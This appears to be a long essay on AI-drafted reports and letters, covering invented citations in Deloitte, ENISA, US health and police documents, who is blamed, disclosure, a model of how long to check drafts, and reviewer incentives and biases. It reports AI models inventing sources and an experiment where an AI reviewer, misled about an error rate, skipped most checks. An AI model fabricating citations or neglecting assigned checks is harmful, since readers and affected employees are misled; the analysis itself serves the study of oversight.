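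Press accounts of the refund conflict. iAfrica reports that Deloitte refunded $290,000 out of $440,000, but Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, gives $290,000 as the price of the whole report, evidently in US dollars. A spokesperson for Rishniw's department told the trade publication CFO Dive that Deloitte had refunded over A$97,000, which matches the sum in Rishniw's letter. Finance officials gave the same figure at a Senate hearing, according to the Australian Greens' press release *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). The refund was therefore about 22% of a contract worth roughly A$440,000.

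Deloitte corrected the references and the summary of the court case and maintained that its findings and recommendations did not change. The report's web page, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, 2025), records a further corrected version on 3 February 2026.

A month after the Australian refund, a local newspaper, the *Independent*, found similar errors in a 526-page Deloitte report on health care staffing for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador. The province had paid nearly C$1.6 million for the report (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*). Deloitte Canada said it had used AI only to support a small number of citations, and that correcting them did not affect the findings. This defence is harder to accept than it sounds, because the newspaper found that the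 report used invented papers to support conclusions about cost-effectiveness. Without those papers, the conclusions need other evidence, and Deloitte's statement did not identify any.

The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, admitted that two of its 2025 reports on cyber threats contained sources invented by AI. German researchers had found that 26 of the 492 footnotes in one of them, about 5%, were incorrect. In May 2025 the White House dismissed invented studies in its *Make America Healthy Again* report on children's health as "formatting issues" and published a revised version within hours. iAfrica, which describes both cases, mentions no penalty in either. The number of false references evidently does not determine the size of the reaction.

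### A court ruling and a police chief

In June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services set new conditions for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. Among other things, recipients had to teach "body literacy", which the department defined as understanding how the body functions when healthy. Its notices cited seven articles in support. A lawyer for the organisations challenging the policy looked them up and said that five could not be found as cited. Two appeared to be invented, and three had titles resembling those of articles in different journals.

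The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), issued on 19 August, called such references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". That is an inference from the pattern of errors, and the passage cites no direct evidence that anyone used AI. In *Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Judge Cooper (2026) barred the department from implementing the policy until a final ruling but did not reinstate grants it had already terminated, worth about $67 million according to the news site Common Dreams.

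The references carried modest legal weight and take up a few lines of a 61-page opinion. The court also thought that the conditions were probably too vague to follow, ran counter to the evidence on abstinence-only teaching, and departed from earlier policy without acknowledging the change. It would probably have blocked the policy even if every citation had been sound. The press gave the references much more weight. HealthDay's *Community health grants spared for now* (2026) opened with the studies that appear not to exist, and Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026), an unsigned analysis, made them its main subject.

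The ruling also suggests that a public agency is less able than a consultancy to correct a document afterwards. When government lawyers tried to soften the new conditions at the hearing, the court refused to consider their version because it may review only the reasons the agency gave when it made its decision. An agency that later replaced its false footnotes with real ones would presumably have the same trouble defending the original decision.

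Much of the damage to West Midlands Police in England came from the force's answers about an error in an intelligence report. In October 2025, supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv were barred from an away match at Aston Villa on the force's advice. The force's report referred to an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs that the force did not use AI and that the error had come from a web search. In January 2026, he corrected this and said the error had come from Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. The home secretary said she had lost confidence in him, and he retired within days. An official inspection had found other serious faults in the force's evidence, so the invented match alone does not explain his departure. But because of the inaccurate denial, he had to answer for misleading Parliament as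 well as for a mistake in a report.

### Why false references become scandals

In almost all of these cases, someone outside the organisation exposed the error: an academic, a civil rights group, a local newspaper, university researchers, or a lawyer for the other side. Most of them needed little more than a library catalogue and an afternoon. An outsider who looked up ten of the South African draft's 67 references at random would have had about a 64% chance of finding at least one of the six false ones. Ten random checks of the ENISA report's references would have had about a 42% chance of finding a false one.

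An outsider cannot check a summary of a confidential file in this way. The employee may well notice that it distorts what she said, but her complaint usually stays with the employer unless the dispute reaches an employment tribunal whose ruling is public.

The known cases are therefore a biased sample. Suppose organisations issue 100 reports with false references and 1,000 letters that distort a confidential file, and outsiders expose half of the reports but only 1% of the letters. The public then hears of 50 reports with false references and ten distorted letters. Anyone who judged by the news would conclude that false references were the main problem, although distorted letters were ten times as common. These numbers are invented and nobody knows the real ones, but the bias is hard to avoid when one kind of error is much easier to find.

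In the American case, a search was enough to show that a cited article was not in the journal named. Showing that the real articles did not support the department's claims took more work, because someone had to find and read them. Crosscheck reports that one was about sexually transmitted infections among adults with several partners, although the department had cited it for a claim about adolescents' decisions. Litigants trying to overturn a policy will do that reading, but few other readers will.

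Courts expose so many invented citations because opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to look up each case, and judges can do so too. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a worldwide database of rulings on AI-invented material in court filings, which had reached 2,022 cases by 5 September 2026. Only a handful of cases are known in government reports, but those reports have no opponent whose job is to check the footnotes, so the difference does not show that lawyers are more careless than civil servants.

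Charlotin thinks the growth has levelled off. Lawyers may have learned to check their citations, but judges may also have stopped remarking on every instance, and models with web search may now invent fewer cases while still misdescribing real ones. A count of rulings cannot distinguish between these explanations.

A false reference can be a useful warning sign, because an office that lets an invented book through has probably not checked its summaries either. In the Deloitte case, the journalist sent the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations a second list, of wrongly cited court cases, five days after the first query, and Deloitte's own review then found more errors. However, a grievance letter typically cites only the employer's own policies and file, which gives an outsider no reference to look up, so the absence of false references is not evidence that the letter is fair.

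Better tools may lead organisations to fix invented references but not distorted summaries. Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI*, covers another consultancy's report that contained AI hallucinations. The article also includes a warning from GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text, that invented citations are on the rise. As software makes references easier to check, outsiders will catch more invented ones, and organisations that fear embarrassment will fix them before release. Public cases could then become rare while distorted summaries remained as common as before. To find those, an organisation would have to compare a sample of its letters with the files they were based on.

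### The cost of admitting to AI

All of these losses began with an error, but an author can also lose trust over a document with no errors if readers learn that an AI wrote it. In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann report thirteen experiments in which participants judged professors, supervisors, analysts, investment funds and others who either did or did not disclose using AI for a task. In all thirteen, participants had less trust in those who disclosed it. Rewording the disclosure or making it compulsory did not remove the effect. The effect was smaller, but still present, among participants who liked technology or thought AI was accurate. Schilke and Reimann argue that trust falls because people see using AI in such work as less legitimate, as a departure from how a professional is supposed to do the job.

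For their 2025 paper *Professionalism and Trustworthiness in AI-Assisted Workplace Writing*, Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman surveyed 1,100 American professionals about congratulatory messages written with varying amounts of AI help. When a supervisor had used little help, 83% considered the message sincere. When the supervisor had relied heavily on AI, the figure fell to between 40% and 52%. Ratings of professionalism fell less, from 95% to around 70%.

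A message of congratulation is an extreme case, because its value depends almost entirely on the sender having meant it. A chronology of emails doesn't need to be sincere, but a grievance letter often includes an apology or a statement that the organisation has taken the complaint seriously, and there the penalty could well be just as large. The same worry applies to praise in an appraisal.

These results give organisations a reason to keep quiet. Schilke and Reimann found that trust falls further when a third party exposes the use of AI than when people disclose it themselves. Advocates of disclosure often stress this finding, but it is weaker support than it looks because exposure is uncertain. If disclosure harms an organisation by *D* and exposure harms it by *E*, keeping quiet does less harm on average whenever the chance of exposure is below *D*/*E*. If exposure is twice as harmful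 as disclosure, that threshold is one half. The chance is probably much lower for a confidential letter, so organisations have a self-interested reason to stay silent about the very documents that outsiders are least able to check.

The better argument for disclosure is that an employee who learns that an AI drafted the letter she received knows to look for an email that nobody sent or a remark that nobody made. Her lower trust may then be useful caution. It does harm when she dismisses a sound decision because an AI drafted the letter, and this will sometimes happen in organisations with good reviewers. Disclosure also matters between organisations. Deloitte's failure to tell its client about the AI was one of the two grounds for the repayment, and iAfrica reports that the Canadian government now requires bidders to disclose every intended use of AI.

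On balance the case for telling the recipient is stronger, at least where a letter decides something about her, because she has the most to lose from an error and should not be the only one who doesn't know how it might have arisen. A label such as "written with the help of AI" tells her little, though. It would be more useful to tell her, provided it is true, that the investigator made the findings, a model drafted the wording, and a named person compared the draft with the interview notes. No experiment seems to have tested whether a statement this specific reduces the penalty for a grievance letter, and there is reason to doubt it would, because other wordings have failed.

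### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that blame for an automated system's failure tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control over what the system did. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's metaphor, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, made fatal mistakes. Public attention went largely to those mistakes, and much less to the design that had left the pilots unprepared.

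The idea contains two claims that can be tested against a case: that the person had little real control, and that they were blamed anyway.

The South African case fits the second claim better than the first. Malatsi directed blame at officials below him by promising "consequence management for those responsible for drafting and quality assurance". But those officials could have prevented the error, since checking 67 references at five minutes each takes less than six hours. This looks like ordinary carelessness unless they had no time to check, which the public accounts leave open.

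Deloitte's *Apology* (2025), a letter of 14 October from its Australian chief executive, accepts responsibility on the firm's behalf for a failure to follow appropriate review and oversight processes. Six weeks earlier, the firm had written to the Department of Finance that staff did review the output, in line with its policies. That review may have been poor, but the two letters are difficult to reconcile. In December, Accounting Times' *Partner responsible for Deloitte AI bungle reportedly leaving the firm* (2025) relayed a newspaper report that the partner in charge was "retiring" from the partnership. A partner has the authority to decide how staff check a report, and so shared responsibility for the failure. The people who typed the prompts remain anonymous. In the West Midlands, the blame also fell on someone senior, a chief constable who had not typed the query himself.

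The famous cases give Elish's idea only limited support, but they may be poor evidence against it because the selection effect applies here too. Public scandals attract ministers, journalists and parliamentary committees, who want a senior person to answer. When an appeal exposes an error in a grievance letter, the office will more often trace it to whoever signed the letter. Suppose the signer is a head of department who received a finished draft, 200 pages of evidence she had no time to read and a dozen other letters to approve that day. Both of Elish's claims then hold, because she could not realistically have caught the error and her name is on the letter. Disciplining her would leave in place the workload that caused the failure, and the manager who set that workload would escape criticism.

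It is fair to blame the person who signed a document for an error only if she could have found it. For example, it is reasonable to blame her for a misquoted policy clause, but not for the absence of a witness whom the investigator never interviewed.

Some of the harm falls on people who had no part in the document. Gail Tomblin Murphy, a nursing academic in Nova Scotia, found that the Newfoundland report cited a nonexistent paper under her name and those of six supposed co-authors, only three of whom she had worked with. Burton Crawford had to confirm to a journalist that she had not written two books attributed to her. Even after the refund, Australian taxpayers had paid about A$342,000 for a report that needed correcting twice.

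## How much checking a draft needs

An organisation that holds a reviewer responsible for missed errors has to decide how much time to give her to find them. Lijo offers a way to calculate this by treating checking as a search. He uses mathematics from B. O. Koopman, who studied how best to use limited search effort, first in a 1946 report for the US Navy.

### The value of one more minute

The calculation needs four numbers:

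- *q*, the chance that the draft contains an error
- *κ* (kappa), the average time it takes to find an error that is there
- *R*, the time it takes to repair an error found before the document goes out
- *c*, the cost of an escaped error, in minutes of work for whoever has to deal with it later

Lijo assumes that a reviewer who reads steadily has the same chance of finding an error in each minute until she finds it. The chance that she has not found it after *V* minutes is e^(−*V*/*κ*), where *κ* is the average time she takes to find an error. If *κ* is 20 minutes, she finds 63% of errors within 20 minutes, 86% within 40 and 95% within an hour.

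The expected cost of a draft that she checks for *V* minutes is

*V* + *q*(1 − e^(−*V*/*κ*))*R* + *q*e^(−*V*/*κ*)*c*

The three terms are the time she spends checking, the expected time spent repairing an error she finds, and the expected loss, in minutes, from an error she misses. One more minute of checking saves *c* − *R* if an error is present, she has not yet found it, and it turns up in that minute, so the expected benefit is *q*e^(−*V*/*κ*)(*c* − *R*)/*κ*. This benefit shrinks as she goes on, and she should stop when it falls to the one minute she spends to get it.

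At the start, when *V* is zero, the benefit is *q*(*c* − *R*)/*κ*. Checking is therefore worth starting only if *q* is above the threshold

*q*† = *κ*/(*c* − *R*)

Above the threshold, the best checking time is

*V*\* = *κ* ln(*q*/*q*†)

The chance that the document goes out with an error is *q*e^(−*V*/*κ*). At the best checking time, this equals *q*† for any *q* above *q*†. A reviewer spends longer on drafts from a worse model, but she stops at the same remaining risk. A better model therefore saves her time without making the documents she signs any more accurate. Accuracy improves only once *q* falls below *q*†, when she does no checking and catches no errors.

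### A grievance letter in numbers

Suppose that one draft grievance letter in ten contains an error, which takes 20 minutes on average to find and 15 to repair. A missed error leads to an appeal and a new investigation, which together take 6,000 minutes, or 100 hours. These values are invented to illustrate the model. The threshold is 20/5,985, or 0.33%, so the reviewer should check for about 68 minutes, and about one letter in 300 will still go out with an error.

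The table compares this case with three others. Total cost includes checking, repairs and the expected cost of escaped errors.

| Case | Error rate *q* | Time to find *κ* | Best checking time | Errors that escape | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 10% | 20 min | 68 min | 0.33% | 89 min |
| More accurate model | 1% | 20 min | 22 min | 0.33% | 42 min |
| Draft that is easier to check | 10% | 5 min | 24 min | 0.08% | 30 min |
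| Omission | 10% | 600 min | none | 10% | 600 min |

With a model that errs a tenth as often, the reviewer saves 46 minutes but misses just as many errors. Cutting the time to find an error from 20 minutes to five, perhaps by putting a page reference beside each statement, saves almost as much checking time and reduces missed errors by three-quarters. Lijo presents this as a formal version of Fok and Weld's case for verifiability. On these numbers, an office choosing between a slightly more accurate model and one that cites the interview notes should choose the second.

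Checking time also limits how much faster the work can get. If writing the letter by hand takes 240 minutes and checking a draft takes 68, AI can make the work at most 3.5 times faster, even if the draft appears instantly. Lijo applies the same reasoning to GDPval, OpenAI's test of models on professional tasks. On the part of the test he uses, experts took 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to review a draft of it, which limits the speedup to 3.7 times. OpenAI's announcement said the models were roughly 100 times faster than experts, but that figure leaves out the review.

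### Errors that take too long to find

The omission in the table takes ten hours to find on average, because the reviewer has to go through the 200-page file to notice what the letter leaves out. This raises the threshold to 10.03%, just above the error rate, so checking is not worthwhile.

This does not make the draft safe to send, because sending it unchecked carries an expected loss of 600 minutes. An investigator who goes back through the file and writes the letter by hand spends 240 minutes, and if 2% of her letters contain a serious error, those errors add 120 minutes on average. Her total of 360 minutes is well below 600, so she should write the letter herself. The near-tie at the threshold does not change this. If 20% of drafts had a serious omission, the best check would take almost seven hours and the total would exceed 1,000 minutes. Using the draft has the lower expected total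 only if fewer than 6% of drafts omit something serious.

The ten hours apply to a reviewer who doesn't know the case. For the investigator who interviewed the missing witness, *κ* might be a few minutes, so no supplier can state a single value for its product.

### The cost of over-trust

A reviewer decides how long to check a draft based on how often she thinks the model errs. Suppose she thinks it errs in 1% of drafts when the true rate is 10%. She checks for 22 minutes instead of 68, and 3.3% of letters go out with errors instead of 0.33%. She saves 46 minutes of checking per letter but loses about 180 minutes to the extra errors, a net loss of 134 minutes.

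In general, if a reviewer believes that the error rate is *m* times lower than it is, the loss is

*κ*(*m* − 1 − ln *m*)

as long as she still does some checking. A manager who measures only how quickly letters get done will see her as more productive than a careful colleague. Lijo's phrase for this outcome is "faster and worse".

Trusting a draft too little does much less harm than trusting it too much. A reviewer who thinks the error rate is 10% when it is 1% spends 46 minutes more than she should, but the extra checking prevents some errors, so her net loss is only 28 minutes. Someone who does not know the error rate should therefore assume a fairly high one.

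### When checking may stop

Before an office stops checking, it has to show that the error rate is below *q*†. By the rule described earlier, this takes about 3/*q*† clean audits, or 895 for the starting values above. An organisation with 40 grievances a year would need about 22 years to complete that many.

Even a good enough model could easily fail this test. If its true error rate were 0.1%, less than a third of the threshold, it would have only about a 41% chance of producing 895 clean letters in a row. The requirement also rises as checking gets faster, because quick checks remain worthwhile at much lower error rates. When an error takes five minutes to find instead of 20, the office needs almost 3,600 clean audits before it can stop checking.

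The rule is more practical where volumes are high and errors do little harm. Suppose an error in a routine acknowledgement letter wastes two hours if it escapes review, but takes five minutes to find and one to repair. The threshold is then about 4%, and about 70 audits that find no errors are enough. A large complaints office could complete those in a week.

### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested part of the model on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked short financial briefs drafted by a smaller AI model. Each brief contained nine figures from company filings, and Lijo altered one figure in some of them. The reviewer could look up the source of any figure. Its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile when more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

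When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, the reviewer checked more figures as the rate rose. The model predicts a gradual increase, whereas in 96% of reviews the reviewer looked up either none of the nine figures or all of them. It checked none in three-quarters of reviews at a 2% error rate, and all nine in every review at rates of 10% or higher.

He then told the reviewer that the error rate was 3% when it was really 30%. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. When it knew the true rate, no brief did. Under the time values set in the instructions, over-trust saved 21 minutes per brief but lost 135. A warning to treat the stated record as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing.

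As Lijo himself says, this is not evidence about people. The reviewer was a single model following costs written into its instructions, and the errors were artificial because the drafting model made no mistakes of its own in 140 briefs. The experiment is still a warning to any office that plans to have one AI check another's drafts, since a flattering description of the drafting tool could stop most of the checking.

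### When the reviewer does not bear the loss

The reviewer in Lijo's model counts the whole loss from an escaped error, including the part that falls on other people. An employee who spends her own effort on checking may count only her share. Suppose her share is a tenth of the 6,000 minutes, in awkward meetings and extra work. With the starting values for the grievance letter, she does best to check for about 21 minutes instead of 68, and ten times as many errors escape. If her share is less than 215 minutes, she does best not to check at all. She knows the error rate and reasons correctly, but she checks less because her losses from an error differ from her employer's.

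*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) develops this conflict in detail. In its model, a worker can do a task by hand, or give it to an AI and either accept the result or check it. Workers differ in how efficiently they do the task and how reliably they catch the AI's errors. Each worker chooses what is best for herself, but the employer usually has more at stake in the result and may bear only part of the burden of the worker's effort.

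In this model, small differences in ability can produce abrupt changes in behaviour. A worker's gain from delegation is proportional to the share of tasks she delegates, so her best choice is to delegate either none or all of them. In Huang and colleagues' example, workers succeed at 75% of tasks and the AI at 65%. Their formulas imply that a fairly efficient worker who scores 0.35 on their scale of checking ability does everything by hand. A colleague who scores 0.36 delegates everything, catches about 35% of the AI's errors and succeeds at 74% of tasks. Delegation suits her, but it doesn't benefit her employer because she would have succeeded at 75% by hand.

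A better AI can make results worse in the same way. Suppose the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%. Before the rise, an equally efficient worker with a poor checking score of 0.1 did the work by hand and succeeded 75% of the time. Under the formulas, she now delegates without checking, and her success rate falls to 70%. An employer who looked only at the AI's test scores would have expected her results to improve.

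Huang and colleagues show how to fit the model to data using one clinician's diagnoses of 38 patients. The clinician got every finding right in 17 cases when working alone and in 15 with the AI's help, which cut the time taken by about a third. The AI alone got every finding right in 14 cases. Under the model, the clinician caught only about 9% of the AI's errors. The two-case difference in the clinician's results could easily be chance, and Huang and colleagues offer the example as an illustration, not a test.

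Their most promising remedy is to reward workers for the checking itself where the employer can observe it. In their example, this leads a wider range of workers to check and reduces the losses from unchecked delegation. Giving workers a larger share of the benefit from success has mixed effects. An office that wants to reward checking needs a record of it, such as notes of which pages the reviewer opened.

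### Paying people to stay vigilant

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, studied how much an employer must pay people to check AI work carefully. According to *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a Knowledge at Wharton summary partly generated by AI and then edited, the pay needed to keep people checking rises sharply as AI errors become rarer. Bastani and Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

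When a reviewer is paid for each correct output, the payment needed to keep her checking equally carefully rises as the AI makes fewer errors. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a more general version of this result, but a simple case shows how it works. In this case, a reviewer catches an error with probability *e*, at an effort cost of *e*²/2, and her employer pays her *B* for each correct output. She collects *B* without any effort whenever the AI is right, so effort raises her expected pay by only *qeB*, where *q* is the AI's error rate. Her best choice is therefore *e* = *qB*. To make her catch half of the errors, the employer must set *B* at 5 when the AI errs 10% of the time, 50 when it errs 1% of the time, and 500 when it errs 0.1% of the time.

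More elaborate payment schemes do not solve the problem. Yin and colleagues show that if pay depends only on accuracy, the amount needed to sustain a given level of reviewer effort grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero. The same is true when pay depends on random spot checks, because a reviewer who does nothing will usually pass those too.

The paradox is weaker than it sounds in one respect, because it concerns the cost of keeping effort constant, and effort should fall as an AI model improves. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who bears the full loss from any error she misses checks for the right length of time at every error rate, and her stake does not have to rise. However, an employer that could only reward her would have to offer a reward worth about 100 hours of work for every letter without an error. Punishing the rare error would cost the employer much less, but Yin and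 colleagues exclude this option by assuming that payments cannot be negative. A penalty large enough to work would also ruin a reviewer over one missed error after hundreds of sound letters, and she might have missed it even after a careful check.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors in a small share of drafts and paying the reviewer a bonus for each one caught. In the simple case above, planting errors in 5% of drafts and paying a bonus of 10 produces the same reviewer effort of one half, at an average cost of 0.25 per draft, however accurate the AI is. This works only if planted errors look like real ones. Someone must also make sure that no planted error reaches an employee.

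Knowledge at Wharton lists less attractive responses: delaying the adoption of a better AI, doing without human oversight and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged. A firm would do better to choose an AI with predictable weaknesses, so that people know where to look for mistakes. Few administrators are paid for each correct letter, so the figures do not apply directly to an office. But promotion and discipline also depend on visible mistakes, so they give people much less reason to check carefully when mistakes are rare.

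### Whether people respond to the cost of checking

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence that people weigh the effort of checking. In five studies, 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with the help of a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced how often people accepted wrong answers on harder mazes, where checking the explanation was much less work than solving the maze, but made no difference on easy ones. Explanations that were easier to follow reduced over-reliance further, as did higher pay for correct answers.

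These results support the parts of the theory that matter most here, namely that people check more when checking takes less effort and when they gain more from being right. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that over-reliance is partly a strategic choice and not an inevitable feature of human thought. But anyone can see whether a line crosses a wall in a maze, and a small cash bonus is quite unlike the stakes of a grievance. The studies therefore show the direction of the effect but give little idea of its size in an office.

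A field experiment supports the same conclusion about accuracy. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés, some of them with AI recommendations. According to Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*, recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly, while those with a weaker AI stayed more alert. Under Lijo's model, reviewers should spend less time on a better AI's output, so the reduced effort alone does not show that the recruiters were wrong, though following the recommendations blindly is harder to defend.

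Lijo's reanalysis of a study of consultants weighs the time saved by using AI against the additional errors. On a task that the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly, consultants without AI were right 84.5% of the time and took 37.7 minutes. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes but were right only 60% of the time. The AI was worth using only if undoing a wrong answer took less than about 48 minutes. The consultants may have trusted the AI too much, or they may have cared little about an experimental task, and it is impossible to tell which from the data. Incentives do not fully explain weak checking, and a later section covers its psychological causes.

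### Where the assumptions fail

Lijo's model allows at most one important error per draft. If errors were independent, a reviewer could apply the formula to each statement separately and give more time to the statements that matter most, as in the earlier sentence-by-sentence example. But errors in a letter often share a cause. If the prompt left out half the emails, the draft may get the dates, the summary and the finding all wrong. A reviewer who finds one error should therefore raise her estimate of *q* for the rest of the letter and keep looking, even if that takes longer than she had planned. The model also assumes that every repair is sound, which is doubtful if she asks the AI to make it.

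The assumption about detection is even less realistic, because it describes someone searching with no idea where the error is. If a quotation is wrong 3% of the time and takes two minutes on average to check, the formula gives it nine minutes, but a reviewer who has compared it with the interview notes gains nothing by looking again. Lijo tried other detection patterns and found that the logarithmic rule for checking time failed and the escape rate was no longer constant. Over-trust still never led to more checking or fewer escaped errors.

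Lijo's result that better models do not reduce escaped errors holds only for errors that a longer check would eventually find, and some errors are impossible for a given reviewer to find. Suppose a fifth of the errors in grievance letters concern things that are not in the file. At a 10% error rate, 2% of letters contain an error that no amount of checking will reveal, and with the starting values another 0.33% go out with an error that the reviewer could have found. If a more accurate model lowers the error rate to 1% and makes hidden errors less often in the same proportion, the total share of letters sent with an error falls from 2.33% to 0.53%.

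Nobody knows *q* or *κ* for grievance letters. An office could estimate *κ* by timing reviewers on drafts with known errors, but it would have to count the errors they never found, or the average time would look much too short. Estimates of *q* from audits have the same weakness. The formulas are more useful for comparing options than for setting a timetable. They also assume the reviewer has enough time. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, says that the number of documents multiplied by the time each needs must not exceed the hours available. At 68 minutes a letter, someone with 30 hours a week can check 26 letters, and a 27th will take time from the others.

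The hardest assumption to accept is that harm to a person can be measured in minutes. Doubling *c* adds only about 14 minutes to the best checking time for the grievance letter, but it halves the number of errors that escape. Two managers who disagree about how serious a wrong finding is might therefore set similar checking times and produce quite different numbers of wrongly treated employees. In the method's defence, any limit on checking implies some weighting of errors against time, and it is more honest to state that weighting. But a figure in minutes does not show that the organisation saves the time while the employee loses her job or her reputation.

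The threshold also depends on whose losses the organisation counts. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that only 2% of serious errors in grievance letters are ever discovered. An employer that counts only its own losses would value an escaped error at 2% of 6,000 minutes, or 120 minutes. The threshold would rise to 19%, and the employer would save time by checking nothing, even though one employee in ten would receive a letter with a serious error.

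## Why reviewers miss errors in drafts

A reviewer with the file, enough time and good reason to be careful can still approve a draft that contains a serious mistake. In a 2025 experiment, Biro and colleagues showed 20 primary care doctors 18 messages from patients, each with an AI-drafted reply that the doctor could edit before sending. Four of the replies contained errors. According to PcMED Project's summary of the experiment, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, the doctors on average left two-thirds of the faulty replies uncorrected, and only one doctor corrected all four. They did not seem to suspect that they had missed anything, since 90% agreed in a survey that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

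This was a simulation, so some doctors may have been less motivated to take care than they would be with real patients, which may explain part of the result. Psychologists have described several other reasons why reviewers miss errors. These are easy to confuse because each can lead someone to sign a wrong letter, but a reviewer who never opened the interview notes needs a different remedy from one who read them and explained away what she found.

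### Automation bias and complacency

Much of the early work on automation bias came from aviation. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to watch the gauges in a simulated flight. Some had help from a computer that was usually right. When the computer failed to report an event, the students who relied on it missed the event about 41% of the time, compared with about 3% for students who watched the gauges unaided. Many also followed a wrong instruction from the computer even though the gauges contradicted it.

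Complacency is checking a system too little because it usually works. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concluded that it arises mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention, and that it affects experts as well as novices. Parasuraman and Manzey thought complacency overlapped with automation bias because attention is central to both.

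The distinction between complacency and automation bias is still useful when reviewing a grievance letter. Suppose a draft quotes Ms Hall as saying that she never heard the manager's remark, but leaves out that she was wearing headphones. A complacent head of department would not open the interview notes, while one with automation bias would read the line about the headphones but assume the omission was justified.

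Both kinds of behaviour appear in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), in which Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm, of people checking the work of a web-browsing AI agent. In the first study, one participant read in the agent's log that it had put three items in a shopping basket and believed it, although the website's basket held only two. Another noticed that the agent was taking prices from an unofficial website and said this rather defeated the point, but decided to trust it anyway.

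The second participant was working on the hardest task, calculating how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them found the correct answer.

Complacency may get worse as the AI gets better. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* describes an experiment in which recruiters judged applicants' mathematical ability with help from an AI. Collins explains that the data came from an international test of adult skills, so the right answers were known but not obvious from the application. Recruiters put less effort into each résumé when they had a better AI. Big Think reports that they also did worse than recruiters with the weaker AI, and that only the group with the weaker AI improved with practice.

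That account is hard to reconcile with the claim that the first group followed the AI blindly. If they had copied its every recommendation, they would have been exactly as accurate as the AI. To do better than that, recruiters with the weaker AI would have had to add a great deal of good judgement of their own. This is possible, but the fall in effort is the more reliable result.

### Anchoring and confirmation bias

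Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first figure or version one sees, even with no reason to trust it. In a 1974 demonstration, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had people watch a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimate the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45 when it stopped at 65.

A draft letter is a much more plausible starting point than the wheel of fortune used in a well-known anchoring experiment. A reviewer who reads that a reminder to the manager is proportionate may consider a sterner reminder but never think of mediation. A letter drafted by a junior colleague could have the same effect, which is one way to tell anchoring from automation bias, since automation bias depends on the draft coming from a machine.

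The evidence from real drafts is indirect. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In one, cancer specialists wrote more similar replies when they worked from AI drafts. In another, doctors kept a draft's pleasantries but changed its substance. People may therefore anchor more on wording than on content, though neither result isolates anchoring. The specialists' replies could also have become more similar because the drafts reminded them of the same important points.

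Confirmation bias leads people to seek and favour evidence for what they already believe, and to discount evidence against it. That belief may come from the draft or from elsewhere. A head of department who already thinks an employee is difficult may read the file in a way that supports rejecting her complaint, whoever wrote the letter.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies of people judging a language model's answers to questions outside their own expertise. In the first, 192 online participants each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They guessed alone, discussed the question with an older OpenAI model and then answered again. The researchers had asked the model the questions directly beforehand, and they gave each participant exactly one that it had answered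 wrongly.

Participants were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after the discussion. They would have scored 75% by accepting the model's original answer every time. That answer was wrong in 192 cases, and participants ended up right in 72 of them, or about 38%. This overstates their skill at finding errors, because in 20 of the 72 the model gave the right answer during the conversation. Participants succeeded by drawing out contradictions or combining what they had learned from different questions in only 40 cases, about one in five of the 192.

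Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both possible answers before the discussion. They did better than the others when the model was wrong, but not significantly better overall.

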